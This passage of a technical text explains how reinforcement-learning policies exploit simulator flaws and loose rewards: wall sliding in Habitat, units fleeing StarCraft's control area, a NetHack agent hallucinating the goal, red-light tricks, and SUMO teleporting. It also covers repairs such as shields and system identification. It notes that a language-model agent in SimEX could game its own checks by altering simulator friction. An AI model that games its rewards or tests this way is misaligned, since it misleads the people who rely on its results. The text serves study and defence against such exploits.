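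The effect of sliding on training is less clear. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that rely on sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but the three models trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 on their robot, against 0.55 for the six trained without it. Among the models using colour images, the one trained with sliding scored 0.61 and the two trained without it scored 0.33 and 0.44. The best model, which scored 0.74, used depth images and was trained without sliding. Only the six models trained without sliding were also trained with random movement errors, so these results can't separate the two effects.

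A further test, in simulated scans of homes and other buildings, shows the need for a control policy that never trained with the exploit. Switching sliding off lowered SPL by an average of 0.27 for the three models trained with sliding and by 0.17 for the six trained without it. Much of the 0.27 drop therefore probably came from the task becoming harder, and only the remainder is evidence that the first three models had learned to depend on sliding.

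### The same setting in later work

Sliding remained on by default in Habitat. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, checked six public code repositories for navigation in Habitat. Five turned sliding off. The sixth, for a method called FGPrompt, contained a settings file that turned sliding off, but the program did not appear to use the file. Monaci and colleagues ran the code and confirmed that sliding was on during training and testing.

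FGPrompt had attracted attention because of its simplicity. Its task is to find the place where a given photograph was taken, which requires comparing the photograph with the current camera view. An earlier system, DEBiT, used a large vision network pretrained to estimate the relative positions of two cameras. FGPrompt used a small network trained only by the navigation reward, yet its reported success rate was 92%, compared with DEBiT's 94%. This suggested that the pretraining might be unnecessary.

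Monaci and colleagues retrained both designs under the same conditions, with sliding either on or off throughout training and testing:

| Design | Success with sliding | Success without sliding |
|---|---|---|
| FGPrompt's small network | 83.6% | 31.7% |
| DEBiT's pre-trained network | 90.5% | 81.7% |

Without sliding, the difference grew from 7 to 50 percentage points. The collision setting that allowed sliding had made a vision network look far more capable than it was under realistic movement. All these tests took place in simulation, so they don't show how either system would perform on a robot.

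### Repairing the environment or penalising the behaviour

Researchers can remove the condition that makes an exploit possible, or leave the condition in place and subtract reward when a policy uses the exploit. Dharna and colleagues illustrate the choice with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. A separate policy controls each soldier or vehicle on one side.

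In early experiments with StarCraft II, Samvelyan and colleagues saw rewards rise and thought their policies were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they found that the units were running out of the area where the policies could control them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently. The researchers changed the logic at the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer intervened. They could instead have penalised the policies whenever it took over.

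The right size for such a penalty is hard to choose. Suppose that a win is worth 20 points, the built-in AI wins 90% of its battles, and a partly trained team wins 30%. Running away is then worth 18 points on average and fighting is worth 6. A penalty of 5 lowers the value of running away to 13, so training still favours it. A penalty of 15 lowers it to 3, which makes fighting better. But earlier in training, when the team wins only 10% of its battles, fighting is worth 2, so running away is still better.

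A much larger penalty would stop the exploit even then, but it might also teach units to keep well away from the boundary to avoid crossing it by accident. They would then miss legitimate chances to retreat or go around the enemy. Changing the boundary removes the benefit of leaving, however skilled the units are.

In general, repairing the environment is better if the behaviour would be impossible in reality. A penalty makes more sense for something the robot can do but shouldn't, such as sending jerky commands that wear out its gears. A penalty may also be the only practical choice if the fault lies deep in a physics engine that the team can't change. The fault then remains, and a policy may learn to exploit it in a way the penalty doesn't cover.

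### How repairs fail

A change to the dynamics can damage motion that was correct before. More damping in the contacts may stop a robot from bouncing off the floor without using energy, but it can also take energy from a legitimate running gait. Limits on actions have a similar drawback unless the real motor has the same limits. If the simulator prevents torque from changing quickly, a policy can't jitter the robot's feet, but it may also be unable to take a fast step to recover from a push.

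Ending every episode at the first collision would prevent wall sliding, but the policy would never learn to back away from a wall. A termination condition can also rule out solutions that work, as the usual height rule did with the humanoid that travelled on its hips. This is a loss only for some tasks, since a robot that has to carry a tray can't move that way.

A patch can also create the conditions for another exploit. Walls stopped OpenAI's hide-and-seek players from running away, for example, but the hiders later used them to get rid of ramps by pushing the ramps through the walls. In the StarCraft project, the policies earned reward for damaging enemy shields, which grow back, so they learned to let the shields recover and damage them again instead of finishing the enemy. Dharna and colleagues report that the policies found the way out of the control area after the researchers fixed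 this, but they don't show that the first repair caused the second problem.

Sometimes patching is enough, as it was for Karl Sims's swimming and jumping creatures.

Even a correct repair can make a task too hard to learn. A policy with FGPrompt's design, trained without sliding, kept getting stuck on obstacles. It rarely reached the last few metres of an episode, so it got little practice recognising the goal. Most of its failures came from stopping too early, in the wrong place.

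### Retraining from scratch or from the exploiting policy

After a repair, the team can train a new network or continue training the old one. A new network starts with no learned behavior, so it doesn't have to unlearn the exploit. The old one may already have useful skills, but PPO changes a policy in small steps, so further training may only produce a slightly altered version of the exploit.

Monaci and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on this choice. They took policies trained with sliding, tested them without it, and then trained them without it for another 100 million steps.

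| Training | FGPrompt's design | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| With sliding only, tested without it | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| With sliding, then continued without it | 65.7% | 79.6% |

For FGPrompt's design, continuing to train the exploiting policy after the repair doubled the success rate. Even without further training, that policy did better than one trained from scratch in the repaired simulator. Sliding had apparently made the task easier at first, letting the policy reach the goal often enough to learn what it looked like, and some of that knowledge remained useful after the repair.

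DEBiT's vision network had already learned to compare images and stayed fixed during this training. Starting from the exploiting policy gave no advantage, and the two-point difference between the final results may be due to chance.

To find out what had carried over, Monaci and colleagues kept only parts of FGPrompt's network. Keeping the vision part and training the rest from scratch gave 38.5% success, while keeping only the part that chooses actions gave 6.1%. The whole network did better than either part alone, so the benefit came from more than improved vision.

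The continued policies were trained for 600 million steps in total, compared with 500 million for those trained from scratch. This probably explains little of the difference, since the researchers found that training levelled off by 500 million steps. A more important limitation is that sliding is a mild exploit, because a policy that slides still has to explore a building and recognise its destination. The warehouse robot that flings itself down the aisle may never have learned to walk, so its policy would have much less worth keeping.

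A case from the game Minecraft suggests that the starting policy can also affect whether training finds an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI project that first trained a network to imitate videos of people playing, then improved it with reinforcement learning. By clicking on a recipe and quickly closing a menu, the network could make an item appear without crafting it. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. A network trained on a broad range of videos learned this exploit, but one trained further on the first few minutes of play, when people make basic tools, did not. The researchers hypothesized that this was because the second network could already craft items properly.

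If a training run takes 15 minutes, as it can for simple humanoid walking, a team can try both retraining from scratch and continuing from the old policy, then compare the results. If a run takes days, it is reasonable to try continuing from the old policy first when most of its behaviour is sound.

### Keeping the old exploit as a test

Habitat's wall sliding came back because the default setting still allowed it and one project didn't override that setting. A permanent test could have caught this by placing the simulated robot beside a wall, driving it into the wall at an angle, and failing if the robot moved along the surface. Such a test needs no trained policy and runs in a fraction of a second.

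Such a test should check what the simulator does instead of reading its settings. Anyone who searched FGPrompt's code for the sliding option would have found a file that turned it off. Habitat projects often combine several settings files, and Monaci and colleagues found it cumbersome to work out which values took effect.

The exploiting policy is also worth saving, because training it briefly in the repaired simulator shows whether it can find the exploit again with small adjustments. Replaying its recorded actions may be too weak a test, since the repair can change the motion slightly and make the old actions fail even if the exploit remains. The team should also keep tests of good behaviour, such as walking up a slope or recovering from a push, and run them all after every change to the simulator.

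### Automating detection and repair

Some recent methods search for faults in the simulator without waiting for a policy to exploit them. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) uses quantities that physics or geometry should keep fixed. For example, if a simulator reports a joint angle as a cosine and a sine, their squares must add up to 1. If a swinging arm has no motor or friction, its total energy must stay constant.

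The program measures how far the simulator departs from each rule and compares this with a trusted reference system. It divides the recordings into 32 blocks and uses a statistical test to decide whether the departures are larger than usual. It then tries to recover the faulty energy formula and work out which physical value is wrong, such as a link mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael deliberately introduced fifteen faults. With no noise added to the observations, the program identified the violated rule in all fifteen and raised no false alarms. It also found the responsible value in all seven cases where a single value was wrong. A standard statistical test given the same measurements did almost as well at finding the violated rule. The benefit therefore came mainly from knowing which physical quantities to measure, and a team could use that knowledge without the more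 advanced algebra.

They also compared 350 pairs of simulator releases across eleven environments. They found no evidence that the physics had changed, but they did find that the Reacher environment calculated part of its observation from out-of-date positions. The method needs a system whose rules are already known. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a simulator to be correct, because a simulated arm can conserve energy perfectly even if the simulator has left out a wall.

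Language models can do more of the repair cycle. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, the task of controlling a robot arm. The agent built a rough simulation of the workspace from a photograph and practised there on tasks it had invented. It then had about ten minutes with the real robot for each task.

After each real attempt, the system replayed the same control program in simulation. If the replay didn't reproduce the relevant behaviour, the agent edited the simulator and replayed the program again. It then proposed several explanations for the failure, wrote a repair to the control code for each, and tested the repairs in the corrected simulator before choosing what to run on the robot next. During its earlier practice in simulation, the agent also retested tasks it had already solved to check that new code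 hadn't broken old skills.

Hu and colleagues report that the resulting programs succeeded in 26 of 30 real trials of folding towels, scanning barcodes and handling plates, while the best competing method succeeded in 3. This is good evidence for the whole system, but it doesn't show how much the simulator corrections contributed. The agent improved a library of robot code instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning, so the experiment covers diagnosis and repair better than retraining.

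Letting the agent judge its own corrections is risky. If a plate slips in reality because the grip was weak, the agent could reproduce the slip by lowering the simulator's friction instead. The replay would match the real trial, but later tests would use the wrong friction. More real trials under different conditions would make such a mistake easier to find.

Writing a new simulated environment is easier than matching a real one. *G-Sim* (2025) points out that earlier systems that use language models to write environments, such as OMNI-EPIC and GenSim, rarely aim to mirror real systems or agree with measured data. The environments they write can supply varied practice, but may still contain exploits even if they run without errors.

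### Why finding no exploit doesn't prove there is none

Suppose a team trains 20 policies from different random seeds and finds no exploit in any of them. If each run had a 14% chance of producing an exploit, all 20 would still have none about 5% of the time, so the team can't rule out a rate that high. Lowering this upper limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without an exploit. Even then, the limit applies only to the same simulator, training method and length of training, and only if the team would recognise an exploit.

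Longer training can change the result, as it did with box surfing, and so can a better learning algorithm. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for the dungeon game NetHack that had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. The reward function recorded a success in 40% of attempts, which no earlier method had managed. When the researchers looked at the rollouts, they found that the agent stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at random, and when one beside the agent looked like the Oracle, the reward function counted the task as complete.

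Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding the exploit. The researchers suspected that their algorithm found it because it explored more thoroughly. A team that adopts a stronger algorithm therefore needs to test its simulator again, even if the simulator passed every test with the previous algorithm and its code hasn't changed.

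## Rules that physics does not enforce

A car can drive through a red light, a ship can turn into the path of another ship, and a fighter jet can fly within 100 feet of its opponent. The laws of motion allow all of this, so a simulator with perfect physics does too, and an agent trained in it will learn to do these things if they raise its return.

Physics often does not enforce a machine's operating limits within the length of a simulated episode. A motor can run above its rated temperature for an hour, and the damage may appear only months later. Breaking a rule in the real world can lead to fines, worn-out parts, or a collision with someone who expected everyone else to follow it. A simulator includes those consequences only if somebody writes them in. Without them, the gap between simulated and real performance may be close to zero, as it is for a misspecified reward, because a real car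 can run a red light as smoothly as the simulated one did.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) train driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on a real car. Early policies took sharp bends at impossible speeds, so the team added a limit on tyre friction, and cars that entered a bend too fast then ran wide. But a friction limit can't stop a car from crossing a red light, and a later policy learned to do that without a penalty.

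### When running a red light pays

Suppose a vehicle loses one point for every second of its trip and 25 points for running a red light. If waiting at a red light takes 40 seconds, a policy that maximises its return will run every red light it meets, because it loses 15 fewer points each time.

If w is the cost of waiting, p is the penalty and q is the probability that the simulator detects a violation, then running the light pays whenever

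```
q × p < w
```

Ignoring the discount factor and assuming perfect detection, running lowers the policy's expected return once the penalty exceeds 40. If the simulator detects only half the violations, a penalty of 25 subtracts an average of 12.5 points per violation, and the penalty has to exceed 80 to make running a net loss. At 10% detection, it has to exceed 400.

An enormous penalty can distort legal driving. Suppose a green light has a 5% chance of turning red before the car clears the line. With a penalty of 400 points, approaching that light carries an expected penalty of 20 points, so the policy would take a 19-second detour to avoid the junction.

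The formula also assumes that the simulator misses violations at random. If detection depends on how the car drives, the policy can learn to commit only the violations that the simulator misses. For those violations q is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter them.

The simulator draws each traffic light as a coloured stop line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises any vehicle that crosses the line while it is red. The Tartu policy learned to avoid this penalty by driving around the end of the line in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the policy's red-light violations in another simulator, CARLA, and attribute about 16% to this trick. They propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red, which a car couldn't avoid by changing lanes.

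They suspect that the other 84% came from a difference between the two simulators' rules. Those cars had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red, which was legal in the training simulator, but CARLA counts a violation if the car has not yet fully entered the junction.

### Alternatives to a penalty

An engineer can instead end the episode at the first violation. The policy then loses any reward it could have earned later, which discourages violations if most of the reward still lies ahead. In the red-light example, ending the episode would encourage violations because the policy would escape further negative rewards, just as a walking robot may fall over to escape them.

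The ending therefore needs its own penalty, larger than any penalties the policy could avoid by ending the episode early. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, use such penalties to train a simulated container ship. An episode ends with a penalty of 40 points if the ship stops, or 50 if it collides. Even a well-chosen penalty doesn't prevent the violation that ends the episode.

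A stricter method is to remove the forbidden action from the policy's choices. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a policy controls the traffic lights at a junction. Before each decision, the program works out which signals the standard "ring-barrier" constraints allow. These constraints keep conflicting streams of traffic from having a green light at the same time. The policy chooses only from the permitted signals, so it can't break the constraints even in its first training episode.

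This works well when a single action breaks the rule. Running a red light is harder to prevent because the violation may become unavoidable before it happens. A car travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs

```
14² / (2 × 4) = 24.5 metres
```

to stop. If the program first forbids the car to continue when it is 10 metres from the line, the car will cross anyway.

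A *shield* is a filter that blocks or replaces actions that would break a stated rule. A good shield also blocks actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. In this example, it would require full braking at least 24.5 metres before the line. Krasowski and Althoff distinguish three designs. Action masking removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, action replacement substitutes a permitted action if the policy chooses a forbidden one, and action projection changes a forbidden action to a nearby permitted one.

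A shield can run on the real machine as well as in training, but its guarantee depends on how accurately it models the machine. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 33 metres to stop. A shield designed for a dry road will act too late. Errors in the simulator's physics can therefore matter even for a rule that physics does not enforce.

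### Limiting the average number of violations

A *constrained Markov decision process* gives violations a separate cost instead of including them in the reward. The problem is then to

```
maximise J(π)   subject to   C(π) ≤ d
```

where J(π) is the expected return, C(π) is the expected total cost per episode, and d is the most the designer will accept. If each violation costs 1, setting d to 0.1 allows an average of one violation every ten episodes.

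A common way to solve this problem uses a penalty whose size, λ, changes during training:

```
L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ [ C(π) − d ]
λ  ←  max( 0,  λ + η [ C(π) − d ] )
```

Here L is the Lagrangian, which the policy is trained to maximise, and η sets how fast λ changes. If the policy breaks the rule more often than the limit allows, λ rises, and if less often, λ falls.

Suppose every trip has one red light and waiting at it loses 40 points, with d = 0.1, η = 2 and λ starting at 0. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the policy adapts fully after each update of λ. The policy runs every light at first, so C is 1 and λ rises by 1.8 per update. After 23 updates λ reaches 41.4, and the policy starts to wait. C drops to 0, and λ falls by 0.2 per update until it is below 40. The policy then runs every light again.

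From then on, the policy runs every red light for about one update in ten. The average over training meets the limit of 0.1, but each version of the policy runs either every red light or none. An engineer who saves the final version could get either kind. Real policies change more gradually, and averaging several versions can help, but an average over training still guarantees little about a particular policy.

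With this method, the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty, but the simulator must still detect violations accurately. If it misses half of them, a limit of 0.1 actually allows 0.2. The limit also doesn't control which violations occur, so if waiting times vary, the policy will tend to use its allowed violations to avoid the longest waits.

| Method | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Penalty | Nothing, though a large enough penalty makes detected violations unprofitable |
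| Ending the episode | The policy earns no reward after a detected violation |
| Constrained decision process | The average cost stays within the limit, if training solves the problem |
| Removing the action | The policy never takes an action that the program correctly identifies as forbidden |
| Shield | The machine follows the stated rule, if the shield's model is correct and a permitted action always exists |

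### Turning a legal text into a checkable condition

All of these methods need a program that can recognise a violation, but traffic laws are written for people who can interpret words such as "safe" and "early". *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates each rule in two steps. *Codification* turns the sentence into a logical formula, and *concretisation* gives each term in the formula a precise meaning. The formula has a premise, which states when the rule applies and can include exceptions, and a conclusion, which states what the vehicle must do.

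The formulas often use temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic. G(φ) means that φ is true at every future step, and F(φ) means that φ is true at some future step. A subscript can limit either operator to a time interval. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes how researchers have used such formulas to express German and international rules on following distance and overtaking.

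At sea, the main rules are the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGS. If two motor vessels are crossing and risk a collision, the one with the other on its right must give way, and must do so clearly enough for the other crew to notice. With the values that Krasowski and Althoff chose, their version for the ship that gives way is roughly

```
G( crossing encounter persists  ⇒
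     F[0, 130 s]   (the ship makes a clear turn to the right)
     and
     F[60 s, 200 s] (the ships are no longer on a collision course) )
```

A "clear turn" is at least 20 degrees. An encounter "persists" if it would last through the 60-second reaction time with both ships holding their course and speed. The program also holds each ship's velocity constant when it predicts whether they are on a collision course.

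None of these numbers follow directly from the legal text. The formal rule requires a turn of at least 20 degrees, though another crew would hardly notice the difference between 19 and 20. Penalizing every detour encourages the policy to turn no further than the rule requires. The designer also has to tune the numbers together. For example, if the program detects an encounter too late, the ship may enter an emergency before it can finish the required turn.

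Some formulas can also measure how well a vehicle complies. If a rule requires a following distance of 30 metres, a car at 32 metres has 2 metres to spare, and one at 25 metres is 5 metres short. Training can use this margin as a reward, which gives the policy more information than a yes-or-no answer.

Rules can conflict, so the program also needs priorities. Krasowski and Althoff put avoiding an imminent collision first, then the duty to give way, then the duty to hold course. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes representing road rules as timed automata (diagrams of states and timed transitions) and running them together to find conflicts before a vehicle meets one.

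When three ships meet, the COLREGS can require one of them to hold its course for a second ship and turn away from the third. The rules don't specify which duty comes first, and a better simulator can't fill that gap. Krasowski and Althoff argue that regulators need to resolve this conflict before they can allow autonomous ships into commercial service.

### Enforcing the collision regulations

To test whether enforcement works, Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 dangerous encounters between two ships and reserved 30% of them for testing. The policy chose from 48 combinations of turning and acceleration, plus an emergency manoeuvre. They trained all policies with PPO for three million steps and repeated each training method with ten random seeds.

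One group of policies learned from an ordinary reward with a penalty for collisions. A second group had an extra penalty based on the other ship's distance, direction and speed of approach, as a rough stand-in for the COLREGS. A third group had the same extra penalty and a shield that masked every action that broke the formal rules. The first two groups were also tested with the shield added after training.

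| Training method | Shield during test | Reached the goal | Collided | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Rule-based penalty | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Ordinary reward | Yes | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule-based penalty | Yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Trained with shield | Yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

The penalty reduced violations by only about 15%. The shield eliminated them, but adding it after training roughly halved the share of ships that reached their goal. The shield forced ships into avoidance manoeuvres, which probably left them in situations that had rarely or never come up during training. Policies trained with the shield had trained in those situations and reached the goal almost as often as the ordinary policies.

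In the violation figures, a ship that should hold its course adds one violation for every ten-second step in which it doesn't, so a single long swerve can count many times. The zeros follow largely from the design, because the same formal rules define both the permitted actions and the violations. They show that the shield works as intended but can't show whether the formulas capture the law correctly.

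The result for collisions was less certain in advance. The COLREGS require a ship to minimise risk in an emergency but don't define this precisely, so the researchers could not prove that their emergency manoeuvre does so. Their program projects every position the other ship could reach in the next three minutes, within assumed limits on its speed and acceleration. If any of these positions overlaps the policy's path, an ordinary controller takes over. No collisions occurred, but the tests assumed perfect knowledge of the other ship's position and never involved a third ship.

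The researchers also tested the policies on 49 encounters reconstructed from recorded traffic off the US coast. These encounters were easier, and the unshielded policies averaged 0.75 violations with the ordinary reward and 0.82 with the rule-based penalty. Adding the shield after training lowered the share reaching the goal by less than five percentage points. Such a shield interferes less with reaching the goal when it rarely has to intervene, but it is also least needed then.

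### Right of way in self-play

In self-play driving, many copies of one policy share the road, and the policy learns from all of their experience. Apple trained such a policy in its GIGAFLOW simulator on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without any recordings of human drivers. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the policy outperformed the best previous systems on three driving benchmarks.

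The reward penalised running red lights and stop signs, but the size of each penalty varied from car to car, which gave the policy practice among bad drivers. Each car's policy received its own penalty sizes as part of its input. An engineer can therefore change the trained policy's driving style without retraining it, and lowering the red-light setting makes it more willing to run lights. The policy weighs the penalty for breaking a traffic law against its other rewards, so how well it follows the law depends on a setting that somebody has to choose.

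The three benchmarks also differ in how they penalise running a red light. CARLA penalises it almost as heavily as a collision with another vehicle. nuPlan doesn't score red-light violations, but it rewards progress and penalises hard braking, so running a light can raise the score. A high nuPlan score is therefore not evidence that a policy obeys traffic lights.

The GIGAFLOW policy, with its settings chosen for safety, drove an average of 17.5 simulated years between incidents. Sisask and colleagues describe these incidents as collisions and departures from the road, so the figure doesn't measure obedience to traffic law. All the tests were in simulation, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that work on transfer must come before claims about physical driving.

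The Tartu project shows more clearly which rules policies learn without explicit rewards. Its policies received no penalty for crossing a stop line, partly because the map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line would collide if neither slowed down. No collisions occurred, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the car that should have waited.

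Repeating the test with the stop lines hidden from the policy changed who gave way in only one of the 63 encounters, so there was no evidence that the policy used the stop lines at all. The cars had learned to avoid each other because of the collision penalty, and who went first was settled in some other way. This works as long as every driver has learned the same habits, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to stop.

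Pedestrians in the simulator followed fixed paths, and the reward included no rule about giving way to them. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 trials. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it drove in front of them in 15% of trials. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on making self-play drivers more human, says that differences between self-play policies and human drivers are one of the main obstacles to using these policies on real roads.

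More reward terms, such as a penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian, could correct some of this. Giving way is harder to specify. Sisask and colleagues say they haven't yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded at a stop line. They suggest learning such behaviour from recordings of human drivers, which avoids writing the rule down but can't guarantee that the policy follows it.

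Self-play policies do not all learn the same tricks. GIGAFLOW's policy ran very few red lights in CARLA, although Sisask and colleagues believe it used a model of traffic lights similar to theirs. It had about ten times as many parameters as their policy and trained on different maps, but they don't know what caused the difference.

### Head-on attacks in simulated air combat

In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest between programs flying simulated F-16 fighters. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, beat seven competitors and then defeated an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0.

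The Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes how the winning program beat the others. It turned towards its opponent at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training contests, US Air Force and Navy pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on.

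Whether this was an exploit depends on the task. The 500-foot limit exists partly to prevent training accidents, and a real enemy wouldn't have to respect it. But the limit also has a purpose in combat, according to the Center for Public Integrity, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris. If a simulator ends the fight as soon as one aircraft is destroyed, it omits this risk and makes close attacks look safer than they are. That would be a fault in the physics, which would need a different fix from a missing training rule.

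The 5–0 result is good evidence of the program's skill under the contest's rules, but it doesn't show how the program would have done under the limits pilots train with. According to the encyclopedia article *DARPA AlphaDogfight*, a successor was tested on a real aircraft, the X-62A, in 2024. A 100-foot pass there could kill someone, so a policy that had learned this tactic would need retraining with a separation limit, or a shield to enforce one.

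### Cars that disappear from traffic jams

A simulator can also contain a rule that the real world lacks. SUMO, a traffic simulator often used to train signal controllers, "teleports" vehicles that have been stuck for too long. According to its documentation, a vehicle at the front of a queue counts as waiting while its speed is below 0.1 metres per second. After 300 seconds by default, SUMO moves it to the next free stretch of road on its route. If there is no room, the vehicle travels outside the network, where other vehicles don't react to it, until a space appears.

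Waiting at a red light counts towards the 300 seconds after which SUMO teleports a vehicle. In *Teleport and traffic lights*, a reply on SUMO's mailing list, Mirko confirms that no option excludes this time. A signal policy could therefore clear a side street by never giving it a green light.

Suppose the policy loses one point per second for each waiting car. One car is waiting on a side street, and giving it a green light would delay 40 cars on the main road by 10 seconds each, losing 400 points. Keeping the light red loses 300 points, because the simulator teleports the car away after 300 seconds. The policy therefore saves about 100 points by never letting the car through. Without teleporting, the penalty for keeping the car waiting would continue to grow, and the policy would eventually do better to give it a green light.

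The SUMO sources describe how teleporting works but report no policy that learned to exploit it, so exploitation is a risk to test for, not a known case. Teleporting can distort results even if no policy exploits it. In *Changing the re-insertion point of teleport*, Jakob Erdmann explains that teleporting is meant to represent drivers finding a way around an obstruction, but warns that it will likely skew results.

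An engineer can switch teleporting off, but a gridlocked junction may then stay blocked for the rest of the episode. The engineer can also leave it on and keep penalizing the agent for a teleported car as if it were still waiting. Limiting how long any light can stay red would remove the exploit more directly, and real junctions often have such a limit.

The mailing-list exchange *Are the data contains "Teleporting Vehicle" Trust-able?* suggests changing the teleport time to see whether the results change much. It also mentions a rule of thumb from a simulation of Berlin that teleports are not a concern if fewer than 1 in 250 vehicles teleport. The rule may be reasonable when the traffic lights are fixed, but it is less reassuring for a learned policy. In a simulation with 4,240 vehicles, it would permit about 17 teleports, and a policy could use all of them on the same side street.

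Teleporting can also remove the problem a study is meant to examine. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) tests signal controllers on blocked roads. Under the standard rule, SUMO could clear the blockage after five minutes by teleporting the vehicles that cause it. The study therefore exempts those vehicles and the cars queued directly behind them from teleporting. Each car loses its exemption once it moves again, or at most 300 seconds after its path clears. Cars in queues further back can still teleport.

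## Fitting the simulator to the machine

The repairs described so far are made after somebody notices a policy doing something impossible or forbidden. Engineers can also correct a simulator before training, by measuring the real machine and adjusting the simulator until the simulated machine moves the same way. Roboticists call this *system identification* when the equations stay the same and only the numbers in them change. If the equations leave something out, engineers can train a *residual model*, a learned correction added to the physics.

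### System identification step by step

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, describe a method that they have used on more than ten robots, including the four-legged ANYmal:

1. Excite the machine. They hold the robot's body still in the air and command all its joints to swing back and forth, slowly at first and then faster, for 20 to 60 seconds.
2. Record the commanded and measured joint angles, 400 times a second.
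3. Replay the recorded commands in 4,096 copies of the simulator, each with different parameter values.
4. Compare each copy's motion with the recording, choose new values close to the ones that did best, and repeat.

The search looks for the list of parameters p with the lowest offline replay error, measured here on the joint angles q:

```
replay error(p) = (1/T) Σ ‖ q_real(t) − q_sim(t, p) ‖²
```

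For a robot with 12 joints, p contains 49 numbers: four for each joint (inertia, damping coefficient, dry friction and the error in its zero position) and one delay shared by the whole robot. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card. For ANYmal, the search gave a delay of 7.5 milliseconds.

Bjelonic and colleagues keep the feet off the ground because contact would add forces they can't measure. The trunk's weight would also hide the much smaller effects of each leg's inertia and friction.

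The swings have to cover a range of speeds because inertia and delay hardly affect slow swings. Ideally, their frequency should reach half the policy's decision rate, which is the fastest oscillation the policy can command. The suspended ANYmal could reach only 2 Hz, so the researchers settled for twice the highest frequency they expected in its walk.

About 20 seconds of recorded motion was enough to fit the simulator. Three ANYmal policies were then trained with identical rewards. With the policy trained in a simulator built from the design files alone, the robot lost its balance within about three seconds and a crane caught it. With the policy trained in the fitted simulator, it walked at about 0.85 metres per second when commanded to walk at 1 metre per second.

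Other methods use derivatives instead of trial and error to fit the parameters. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) uses a simulator that can calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the motion. The program uses these calculations to determine which way to adjust each parameter. This method also needs only joint measurements, not torque sensors or access to the motor's internal software.

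### When two explanations fit the same data

A low replay error doesn't guarantee the right parameters. Suppose a motor turns a vertical shaft, so gravity has no effect. Let ω be the shaft's speed, u the command, k the motor's strength (torque per unit of command), d the friction coefficient and I the inertia:

```
I × (rate of change of ω) = k u − d ω
```

If the shaft starts at rest and the command stays constant, the solution is

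```
ω(t) = (k u / d) × (1 − e^(−d t / I))
```

The recording therefore gives only two measurements for the three unknowns k, d and I. These are the final speed, which depends on k/d, and the time constant I/d, which is the time the shaft takes to reach 63% of that speed. Doubling k, d and I together changes neither measurement, so a strong motor with high friction and inertia produces the same recording as a weak one with low friction and inertia. A longer recording or more varied commands won't help, because doubling all three doubles both sides of the original equation for any command.

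The extra experiment is to bolt on a weight of known inertia, here 0.1 kg m², and repeat the test. The table uses a command of u = 2.

| | Weak motor, low friction | Strong motor, high friction |
|---|---|---|
| Motor strength k | 1 | 2 |
| Friction d | 0.5 | 1 |
| Inertia I | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Final speed | 4 rad/s | 4 rad/s |
| Time constant | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Time constant with the added weight | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
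| Torque against a fixed stop | 2 N m | 4 N m |

The added weight distinguishes the two explanations because its inertia is the same in both. Pressing the shaft against a scale would also work. The difference matters because, as the last row shows, a policy trained with the wrong motor might wave an arm well but press on an object with half or twice the intended force.

Bjelonic and colleagues faced the same ambiguity, because multiplying a joint's inertia, damping and controller gains by the same number leaves its motion unchanged. They avoided it by treating the gains as known. To check the fitted inertias, they mounted a single hip motor on a frame and attached a half-kilogram mass at three distances from the shaft. The fitted inertia was within 2% of the calculated value for the bare motor and within 15% with the mass attached.

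That test ran with the motor's friction-cancelling firmware switched off. With the firmware on, every fit included an extra inertia about half the motor's own. The robot should therefore use the same firmware settings during identification and afterwards.

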